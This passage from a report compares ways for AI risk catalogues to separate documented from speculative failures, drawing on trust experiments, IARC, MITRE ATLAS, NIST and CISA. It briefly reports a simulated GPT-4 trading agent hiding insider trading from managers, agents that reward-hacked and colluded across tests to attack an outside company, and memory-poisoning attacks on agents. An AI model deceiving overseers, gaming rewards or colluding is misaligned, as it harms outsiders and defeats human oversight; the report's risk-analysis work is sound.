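In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. A catalogue that used these words would therefore make its far-fetched entries look more probable than its compilers meant, and its well-supported entries less probable. A key at the front would not be enough to prevent this, because the first group had a key and still misread the words.

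Printing the numbers in the sentence helped, but most estimates still fell outside the range. Some people may have given their own view of the climate rather than what they thought the authors meant. In FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, one of the researchers says that people let their opinions colour their perceptions. Translation adds another difficulty. In *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the panel's definitions much more than British readers' did.

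Budescu recommends that the panel always print numbers beside the words and change the ranges to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the panel's. Part of this gain comes from the new ranges for the extreme terms being wider, so that they include more answers.

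IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, quote Shreekant Gupta, who thought the panel would do well to consider the findings carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need, because policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of a recent report and none had "raised any serious objection". But people who don't notice that they have misunderstood a word won't object to it. The European Food Safety Authority took the research more seriously, and its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the literature unanimously criticises using words alone.

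### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

Much of the evidence on trust comes from official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one version of the first experiment, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), while others read only that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across this and two other topics, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. With the range, trust was 4.31, and the difference from 4.52 could be due to chance.

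Another experiment used a live article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain to readers, but had no significant effect on their trust in it or in the statisticians who produced it.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. In a further study of 2,309 Britons, they compared the previous week's deaths with a forecast for the coming week. People generally thought the forecast less certain but did not trust it less. This is mildly encouraging for catalogues, though a forecast of next week's deaths is based on far more data than a prediction of a failure that has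 never happened.

These experiments tested uncertainty about a number, but a label on a catalogue entry more often describes the quality of the evidence. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions described the evidence as high quality, some as low quality, and some did not mention its quality.

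The table gives effects in standard deviations, relative to people who saw no statement of uncertainty or quality. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Study | What readers saw | Trust in the information | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, online experiments combined | Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, online experiments combined | Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
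| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Numerical range | −0.11 | Not significant |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Vague sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Schneider and colleagues | "Low" quality label | −0.25 | Not a main outcome |

Schneider and colleagues also found that a "high" label made no significant difference compared with no label. People apparently assume evidence is good unless told otherwise. A speculative entry without a label may therefore get more trust than it deserves, and labeling only the strongest entries will achieve little.

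The lower trust in evidence labelled "low" concerns only the labelled claim, so it is not a credibility cost. Van der Bles and colleagues came closest to measuring such a cost when they asked participants in two experiments how much they trusted government statistics in general. Admitting uncertainty about one figure did not significantly change the answers. But most people have heard government statistics for years, whereas someone new to an AI catalogue has little to judge it by except its entries.

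Broader reviews also find little damage to trust on average. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect may depend on the kind of uncertainty, however. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among scientists slightly lowered it (by 0.12). If this holds for AI, a label that reports expert disagreement is more likely to reduce trust than one that reports missing evidence.

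An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust when the evidence fitted people's beliefs and increased it when the evidence contradicted them. An engineer who doubts that AI systems will evade shutdown might therefore trust an entry more if it is labelled uncertain, while a worried engineer might trust it less. Labels would then be most useful with the readers who complain about speculative entries. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such difference between supporters and opponents of immigration, but their migration figure was the lowest since 2013 and still positive, so either side could have found some support in it.

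None of these experiments tested an AI risk catalogue.

### Specific warnings about AI

An experiment on AI risks is closer in subject but measured a different kind of trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 Americans for a preregistered study of chatbots that give health information. A control group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", below some sample conversations. The other 384 first read cards about particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer. Some cards covered general risks and others health risks, and half of the versions explained how language models work.

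The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or by 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how the models work had no significant additional effect (P = 0.071). The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

Lower trust in the chatbot suggests that people took the cards seriously. But Zhou and colleagues did not ask how much participants trusted whoever wrote the cards, so the experiment can't show whether an implausible card would have discredited the rest. Some comments suggest how that might happen. Some participants questioned cards that didn't match their own experience, and one wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." Even an entry about a documented failure could lose credibility this way if its example comes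 from an old model.

### A register of claims graded from A to E

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, labels his own argument in unusual detail. His subject is whether logs of an AI agent's actions can establish legal facts, such as whether protected data left a company. An appendix divides the argument into 33 claims and grades the support for each:

| Grade | Meaning | Claims |
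|---|---|---|
| A | Canonical or established | 6 |
| B | Well supported | 16 |
| C | Defensible but contestable inference | 10 |
| D | Conjecture, or a claim that something does not exist | 1 |
| E | Unverified or likely to go out of date | 0 |

Janssen also records how much his thesis depends on each claim. If a "critical" claim is false, the thesis fails or needs substantial narrowing, whereas a false "supporting" claim only weakens it. He lists the seven claims that are both critical and graded C as most at risk, so readers can turn to those first. One of them, which a single counterexample would refute, is that no current governance framework by itself produces the kind of record he thinks necessary.

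He gives such a condition for six of the seven. The exception is his claim about what is new in the paper, which a reader could test by looking for earlier work that combines the same elements.

A sentence about expert disagreement, like the one in the International AI Safety Report, gives readers a better idea of the range of opinion than Janssen's register does. The register is easier to check because each grade applies to one short claim. But Janssen graded the claims himself, and gave two thirds of them an A or a B. He has designed an experiment in which panels of experts would try to establish facts from different kinds of record, but has not yet run it. Until somebody does, readers can use the register to find where the argument could fail, but not to judge how strong it is.

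### How labels fail

A label is useless if it fits almost every entry. Cautious compilers may call any failure "emerging" unless it happens every week. In the earlier example of an engineer with a catalogue of 40 documented and 60 speculative entries, suppose the compilers mark all the speculative entries and 30 of the documented ones as "emerging". Only 18% of the "emerging" entries would apply to the engineer's system, which is below the 25% that makes checking worthwhile. The engineer would check only the other ten entries, missing the 15 useful documented ones marked "emerging", and would gain 10*c* instead of the 40*c* possible with accurate labels.

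Readers also overlook labels. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, adding the word "estimated" to a number did not make people see it as less certain. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people often ignore tables that translate probability words into numbers. They tested four formats on 924 people, including one that put the numbers in brackets directly after the words. A catalogue could likewise print "not yet observed" in an entry's name instead of using a code that readers have to look up.

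Authors have a reason to grade their own claims generously, but one honest outsider's grade may not be definitive either, as the range of possible scores for the DeepMind taxonomy showed. Compilers could have two outsiders grade each entry separately and publish both grades when they differ.

Grades also become outdated. Janssen warned readers in July 2026 to check when parts of the EU's AI Act would apply, because the dates might change. That same month, a new law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A grade for an AI capability can become outdated just as fast. In June 2026, a compiler could reasonably have written that agents from separate tests had never worked together against an outside company, but by the end of July this was false. If the label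 is dated, readers can at least tell which evidence the grader could have known about.

### Labels lost in copying

An accurate label can be lost when someone copies the entry. The DeepMind taxonomy marks fraud, scams and targeted manipulation as an anticipated risk, but the MIT AI Risk Repository has no column for that label. The word "anticipated" can get into the database only if it is in the text the compilers copy, and even then users can't filter by it.

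Research papers can also omit the distinction between observed and anticipated risks. Zhou and colleagues based their general cards on the 2021 version of the DeepMind taxonomy and their health cards on another taxonomy. They described the contents of both as "previously documented LLM risks", probably meaning that earlier researchers had written about them. But the 2022 version of the DeepMind taxonomy marks ten of its risks as anticipated, so a reader who took "documented" to mean "recorded in real use" could be wrong about some of them.

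The same label can mean different things in different sources. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% on the IPCC's scale, 66–90% on the European Food Safety Authority's and 60–90% on NATO's. A catalogue that copied "likely" from all three into one column would hide these differences unless it also copied the numbers.

### An example of a full label

The label below is for an entry on biological weapons. Its evidence comes from the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but the label's reviewers, dates and conditions are invented.

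| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name | AI helps novices make a virus in a laboratory (speculative, October 2026) |
| Evidence | One randomised trial of 153 novices using models from mid-2025. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling. |
| Probability | None given, because the evidence is too weak. |
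| Expert agreement | Not surveyed for this entry. |
| Source | Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) |
| Graded by | Two reviewers who did not write the entry. |
| Date | 7 October 2026. Review by 7 April 2027, or sooner if a new trial appears. |
| Upgrade | Change to "demonstrated" if a randomised trial finds that novices with a model complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet. |
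| Downgrade | Add "no effect found" for the models tested if a trial large enough to detect a doubling does not find an increase. |

An upgrade requires comparing people who use a model with people who don't, because some novices in the 2025 trial succeeded without one, and a model user's success alone would therefore prove little.

The condition for a downgrade is hard to meet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many participants as the 2025 trial had. They would also have to finish before newer models made the result obsolete. The entry may remain speculative for years, but readers will be able to see what evidence is missing.

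## Separate tiers and separate documents

Even when speculative entries are clearly labelled, readers have to reach each one before they can decide to skip it. Compilers can avoid this by sorting the catalogue into tiers by strength of evidence or by publishing the speculative entries in a separate document. Readers can then use one part and ignore the other.

Two tiers would let the engineer in the earlier example read only two headings instead of glancing at 100 labelled entries. A separate document also has its own title, so a regulator can cite it in a rule without endorsing anything else the compilers have written. It can have its own authors, admission rule and update schedule too.

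### The cancer agency's groups

The longest-running system of tiers belongs to the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. Since the early 1970s, its panels of scientists have assessed more than 1,000 chemicals, foods, occupations and other possible causes of cancer.

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Tobacco smoke, processed meat |
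| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Red meat, the weedkiller glyphosate |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | The sweetener aspartame, radio waves from mobile phones |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Coffee |

IARC groups agents by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer at some dose, not by how much cancer they cause. When it put processed meat in Group 1, the top tier, in 2015, newspapers compared bacon with cigarettes, which are in the same group. IARC responded by citing estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide and tobacco about a million, roughly thirty times as many.

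"Possibly carcinogenic" is even easier to misread, because it sounds like a moderate level of danger. IARC gave aspartame this label, Group 2B, in July 2023. On the same day, an international committee on food additives left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed it. IARC assessed whether aspartame might cause cancer at all, while the committee assessed whether people consume enough of it for that to be a concern. Many headlines reported only IARC's classification.

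Alan Boobis and other toxicologists complained in 2016 that IARC's method puts processed meat in the same category as mustard gas. IARC argues that somebody has to establish whether a substance can cause cancer before anyone can estimate the risk at ordinary doses, and says it leaves that estimate to other bodies. Under its published rules, "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance.

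This defence answers the charge that the groups are unscientific, but it doesn't prevent the misreading. Few people who see a headline about aspartame will read IARC's rules, just as a table of definitions did little to help readers of the climate panel's reports.

Regulators have kept using IARC's groups despite the confusion, but they have not always preserved the distinctions between tiers. In 2017 California added glyphosate, which IARC had classified as "probably" carcinogenic, to its list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer", because state law relies on IARC's findings. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that California could not force companies to print the cancer warning for glyphosate.

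Readers of an AI catalogue with a tier called "possible risks" might make the same mistake and assume that a possible catastrophe is a mild risk. "Not yet observed" is a safer heading because it can only refer to evidence, and compilers can list expected severity in a separate column.

### MITRE's maturity grades

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025, when the catalogue had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, MITRE added a "technique maturity" field with three grades (*Updates*, 2025).

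| MITRE's grade | Evidence that the technique works | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Research or academic work | Demonstrated |
| Demonstrated | A trial attack or demonstration on a realistic system | Demonstrated |
| Realized | Use by an attacker in a real incident | Documented |

MITRE's sense of "demonstrated" is narrower than the definition given earlier, which also covers academic experiments. The narrower sense is informative because an attack on a bank's working chatbot is stronger evidence than the same attack on a model in a university lab.

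Even the lowest grade requires a technique to have worked in research, so no grade fits a failure that nobody has produced. ATLAS is therefore a good model for separating laboratory results from real attacks, but it can't show how readers treat a tier of purely speculative entries. MITRE appears to accept weaker evidence for ATLAS than for ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations".

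The grade began as a label in a data file. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on the ATLAS website that turns the label into a tier by letting users separate emerging threats from mature ones. A security team with little time can hide everything except real attacks, while a research team can look at what has worked only in a laboratory. Compilers who already label their entries could add such a filter with little work, and readers could choose their own boundary. Cunningham and Dotter don't report how many people use the filter or which grades they hide.

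In September 2025 MITRE added an attack that plants false information in an AI agent's memory, where it can affect later conversations. An unsigned web page, *MITRE ATLAS*, states that Microsoft confirmed the attack in real use in February 2026. If so, the technique went from being listed to qualifying for the top grade within five months.

### Specified and other risks in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, divides risks on a different principle. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess their most advanced models for four specified risks:

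- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, but they judge for themselves whether a model poses any.

This arrangement is nearly the reverse of a ranking by evidence. Loss of control, which was mostly speculative when the Code appeared, is on the compulsory list, while discrimination, which researchers had documented for years, is left to the company's judgement. The first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list, but the third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the draft made parts of the law voluntary. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders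 left the drafting process because it thought the draft neglected the risk to reliable news.

The drafters had a legal reason for the division. The AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much discrimination comes from simple software that other parts of the Act cover. But a regulator in another country who copies the two lists without knowing this may conclude that discrimination is the less certain or less important problem. Compilers need to state what their tiers rank, particularly when they rank something other than the strength of the evidence.

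### Whether a tier boundary can be partisan

A boundary presented as evidence-based can also favour one side. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) ranks "observable" AI risks above "speculative" ones. He counts job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies as observable, and misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people that pursues the wrong goals) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly redesigning themselves to become more capable) as speculative. He wants governments to act on the observable risks immediately and regards the speculative ones as a distraction.

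El Louadi cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as evidence of observable job losses. This figure is a forecast, because a job at risk is one that somebody expects to disappear or change. The table shows that where an entry belongs depends more on its wording than on its subject.

| Subject | Wording with a recorded case | Speculative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Some freelance writers earned less after ChatGPT appeared. | AI puts 300 million jobs at risk. |
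| Control | AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. | A superintelligent AI will pursue goals of its own. |

El Louadi places a speculative version of the jobs concern on the observable level. But for AI control, he chooses the most extreme version of the concern and finds no evidence for it. A researcher worried about AI control could just as easily reverse the hierarchy, putting the Hugging Face attack at the top and 300 million lost jobs at the bottom.

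He does put present-day alignment difficulties on the observable level, but he rates them as highly tractable, partly because he thinks standard techniques have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude. Someone who doubts this would agree with him about the evidence but disagree about how urgent the problem is.

In his hierarchy, he also treats the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" as evidence against it. This argument is weak because for most of that time no computer could have redesigned itself. His finding that nobody had observed the speculative risks dates from November 2025, so it does not cover later events.

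A reader can fairly easily detect a partisan boundary between tiers by applying the upper tier's admission test to the exact wording of every entry in both tiers. If forecasts on one subject pass and forecasts on another fail, the compilers are sorting by something other than evidence. Two outside graders, who are also useful for labels, would guard against this best if they held opposing views on AI risk.

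### What NIST left out of its profile

The simplest way to separate speculative entries is to leave them out and let somebody else publish them. NIST took this approach, at least officially, in its generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024). The profile covers risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems".

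Yet the first of its twelve risks is that AI could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and NIST's account of it begins "In the future". NIST cites research that found language models were minimally more helpful than a search engine for planning biological attacks. It also acknowledges that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes.

The weapons entry fails the admission rule if the rule requires evidence that the harm occurs. One can defend the entry with a looser reading that counts any evidence about a risk, since researchers had studied this one, though most of the evidence was reassuring. But that reading would admit any failure that someone has tested for. That would include AI systems deceiving their users, since Apollo Research had already shown in 2023 that a simulated trading agent built on GPT-4 could hide insider trading from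 its managers.

NIST appears to have written the rule after choosing the risks. Its April 2024 draft covered the same twelve subjects, under slightly different names, and the draft's weapons entry began "In the coming years". NIST added the sentence excluding speculative risks between April and July.

NIST did remove some risks within one category. In the draft, the category on how people and AI systems interact included misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The final definition keeps overreliance and emotional entanglement but drops deception and misalignment. The new rule may explain this, although NIST could also have dropped them to make the category more coherent. Either way, NIST didn't apply the rule consistently, because it kept the risk of AI helping with weapons in the future and cut deceptive behaviour that researchers had already produced in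 a test.

In a forum discussion, *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents*, a commenter complained that the draft's weapons entry was far too relaxed. The House Science Committee's leaders had made the opposite complaint, about speculative claims without evidence, so a single list could hardly have satisfied both.

At least some readers have used the profile without worrying about its least certain entry, the one on weapons. Leung (2026), in *NIST AI 600-1*, recommends that financial companies start with false statements by chatbots, harmful bias and reliance on outside suppliers. She leaves weapons out of these priorities but still treats the profile as authoritative. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine put weapons first among the most significant risks in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), perhaps only because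 NIST had put them first. Two guides can't establish how readers in general behave, but neither suggests that one speculative entry discredited the other eleven.

NIST promised to revise the profile as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks", but set no date and named no evidence that would trigger a revision. Leung described the July 2024 version as still active in April 2026. By then it was almost two years old, and it still excluded risks from systems more advanced than those of mid-2024.

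Politics could also affect a revision of the profile. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the general framework that the profile accompanies. The profile has entries on related subjects, such as false information, bias and the environmental effects of AI. If NIST deleted them for the same reason, the profile would lose entries on documented failures while keeping a speculative one.

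### The list of exploited software flaws

The US government's lists of software flaws are a better-developed example of separate documents. The general CVE list, which caused the dispute among Linux administrators, includes a flaw whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *BOD 22-01*, which created a second list for flaws that attackers have exploited.

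CISA estimated that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known flaws. With about 160,000 on record at the time, that is at most about 6,400. It also noted that many of the "critical" flaws had been demonstrated only in laboratories.

A flaw must pass three tests to join the second list, which CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out:

1. It has a CVE number.
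2. There is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack.
3. There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer.

A failed attack meets the second test, even if the target was a decoy computer, but a researcher's working proof that the flaw is exploitable doesn't. In the terms used for AI catalogues, the list includes documented entries but not demonstrated ones. If CISA isn't certain about a report of an attack, it keeps an internal note and waits for more evidence.

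Under the 2021 directive, federal civilian agencies normally had two weeks to deal with a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. They did not have to fix every flaw on the general list. SecurityWeek notes that the directive did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the directive. Listing is now one of four factors that determine how quickly an agency must act. The others, according to CISA (2026), are whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and agencies can leave the least risky flaws until the system's next major upgrade (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies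 to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that the three-day limit applies when a flaw has been exploited, the affected system is exposed to the public, and attackers can automate the attack and gain full control. Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines.

So CISA kept its list of documented cases but stopped relying on it alone to set deadlines. Compilers of AI risk taxonomies face the same choice. It is useful for a company to know whether a failure has happened, but it also needs to know whether its own product is exposed and how bad the failure would be.

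The two lists share CVE numbers, so an administrator can look up any flaw from the general list and see whether attackers have used it. AI catalogues have no common numbering, so a reader who finds "unauthorised action by agents" in one document and "loss of control" in another has to work out whether they describe the same failure.

A drawback of waiting for a recorded attack is that somebody has usually been attacked by the time a flaw qualifies for the list. CISA found that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day the flaws became public and 75% within 28 days. For most software this delay is tolerable, because everyone else can install the update. A list of AI failures that worked this way would be of little use against a failure that kills a million people the first time it happens.

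CISA's much shorter list did not end complaints about the general one. Administrators began complaining in 2024 about the large number of Linux entries in the general list, more than two years after CISA released its own. They still needed the general list to find flaws that attackers might use next.

### Imagining failures as a separate exercise

CISA's solution leaves open what to do with failures that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes imagining them systematically, in an exercise with its own staff. It divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but nobody has observed, and those that have occurred. An analyst who relies on past events will miss the first two kinds.

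Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then judge how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This helps partly because a person who has spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it more likely than a stranger would.

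They begin with a standard model from insurance. If *N*(*t*) catastrophes occur by time *t* and the losses are *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*).

When the number of failures is independent of their size, the expected loss per year is the average number of failures per year multiplied by the average loss per failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten recorded AI failures happen each year and cost $2 million each. An analyst who uses only the record will expect losses of $20 million a year. Adding an imagined failure with a 0.2% annual chance and a cost of $50 billion raises the expected loss by $100 million, to $120 million a year, which is six times the original estimate.

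But if the underwriters put the chance at 0.02%, the imagined failure adds only $10 million. The answer depends almost entirely on a probability that they have no record to estimate from, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to forecasts of extinction. Separating the writers from the underwriters may remove one source of bias, but it doesn't give the underwriters any data.

Carpenter and colleagues cite a precedent from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, including losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

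The precedent supports only part of the proposal. Insurers had to say what they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that was. They could work this out from their records of the buildings and workers they insured near that corner. An AI developer could similarly list the customers who would lose service if a shared model failed, but estimating the probability of that failure is much harder.

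Still, the Atlanta scenario is a useful model for a speculative document. Insurers could have calculated nothing from the bare statement that "terrorists could use radioactive material." A detailed AI scenario would likewise have to state where the system gets its computing power and which safeguards fail, the steps that Bareis and colleagues found missing from much of the literature. Carpenter and colleagues expect such detail to temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because people can more easily discount an implausible story when they can see its steps. They base this on analysis of a mathematical model.

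Compilers would need to explain that a detailed scenario stands for a class of similar attacks. The chance of a particular bomb going off on a particular corner on a particular day is practically zero, and a critic could ridicule the scenario for that reason.

### What separation costs

A separate document of speculative failures may have few readers. Engineers who are content with the list of documented failures have little reason to open another, and a busy regulator may cite only the document with evidence behind it. Separation is meant to give readers this choice, but compilers who care most about speculative failures may prefer a mixed list for that reason.

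Someone who reads only one of the documents can also miss a failure that combines entries from both. The Hugging Face attack combined reward hacking, a demonstrated failure, with cooperation between agents from separate tests, which compilers might have put in a speculative supplement. An engineer with only the main document would have looked for a single agent cheating on its test. Cross-references would help, but they would bring some of the speculative entries back into the main document.

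Entries may also stay in a tier long after the evidence has changed. IARC classified coffee as "possibly carcinogenic" in 1991 because of a suspected link with bladder cancer, and didn't move it to "not classifiable" until 2016. Clearing a substance completely has proved even harder. IARC only ever put one, a chemical used to make nylon, in its "probably not carcinogenic" group, which it abolished in 2019.

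Even diligent staff would have trouble keeping an AI risk catalogue up to date. If a speculative document has 300 entries and its reviewers can reassess 50 a year, they can review each entry only once every six years. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

Critics may dislike the second document as much as the first. Those who think far-fetched entries make a good list look careless should be satisfied once the entries are removed, provided the new document doesn't embarrass the publisher. But El Louadi objects to governments giving any attention or money to speculative risks. Moving those risks to another document wouldn't answer his objection, and a special report on AI catastrophes might attract more publicity than a few lines in a long table.

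Giving the document to another publisher would protect the first publisher's reputation, but the speculative entries would lose the authority of the first publisher's name. For an entry on a real danger, that could be the most serious drawback.

### Rules for moving entries

Most of these costs are smaller if entries can move between parts quickly and predictably. No AI catalogue has a complete set of rules for this, but compilers could assemble one largely from practices used elsewhere.

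1. Give each entry a permanent number that it keeps in every tier and document, as software flaws do.
2. Publish the evidence needed for each move, which must match the failure as the entry words it. State whether failed attempts and near misses count.
3. When evidence supports only part of an entry, split it. Move the supported part up and leave the rest where it was.
4. Let someone other than the entry's author decide, and publish the reason.
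5. Set a deadline for the decision. CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers have exploited it. A month would be more realistic for AI failures, and would match the monthly updates that MITRE now makes to ATLAS.
6. Move entries down as well as up, for example when a source retracts its report or researchers can't repeat an experiment.
7. Leave a visible record of anything removed. A rejected CVE number stays on the public list so that nobody mistakes it for a valid one.

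A documented entry should not move down a tier merely because the failure has stopped happening. CISA keeps a flaw on its list even after attackers lose interest in it. It removes a flaw only if the manufacturer's update does more harm than the flaw, and restores it after the manufacturer corrects the update. CISA added, removed and then re-added CVE-2022-26925, according to a CISA alert reposted by Vulners.

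The Hugging Face attack shows how the rules would work. Suppose that in June 2026 a speculative document contained the entry "AI agents from separate tests will work together to escape human control and attack outsiders". After the attack became public, a reviewer would split the entry in two. "Agents from separate tests can work together to attack an outside company" would move to the documented list by the end of August, with a link to the investigation. "Agents will work together to escape human control permanently" would remain speculative. Without the rule on splitting, supporters and critics could argue over whether the attack had confirmed the whole entry or none of it.

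The rules also reduce the backlog. If each entry states what evidence would move it, reviewers can search for that evidence instead of rereading all 300 entries. They would still need to look at every entry occasionally, since some evidence will take a form nobody expected.

### Comparing the three formats

The table shows the kind of evidence available on whether each format would make readers more willing to act on a catalogue's documented entries. "Direct evidence", which no cell has, would mean a test of the format with the audience in question and an AI risk catalogue. "Analogy" means evidence from another field or another kind of reader, and "argument only" means reasoning alone.

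| Format | Regulators | Engineers | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | **Analogy.** Stating a numerical range cost official statistics little trust among the public. | **Argument only.** Accurate labels would save engineers from checking entries that don't apply to them. | **Analogy.** Admitting uncertainty raised trust among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted. |
| Tier | **Analogy.** California's law relies on IARC's findings, but "probably" became "known" on the way. | **Argument only.** A filter like MITRE's would let engineers hide entries they can't act on. | **Argument only.** Critics could accept the upper tier, but might dispute the boundary. |
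| Separate document | **Analogy.** CISA built binding deadlines on a list limited to exploited flaws. | **Analogy.** The same list gives administrators far fewer flaws to fix first, but they still need the general one. | **Argument only.** It may satisfy people who object to mixing, but not those who object to the subject. |
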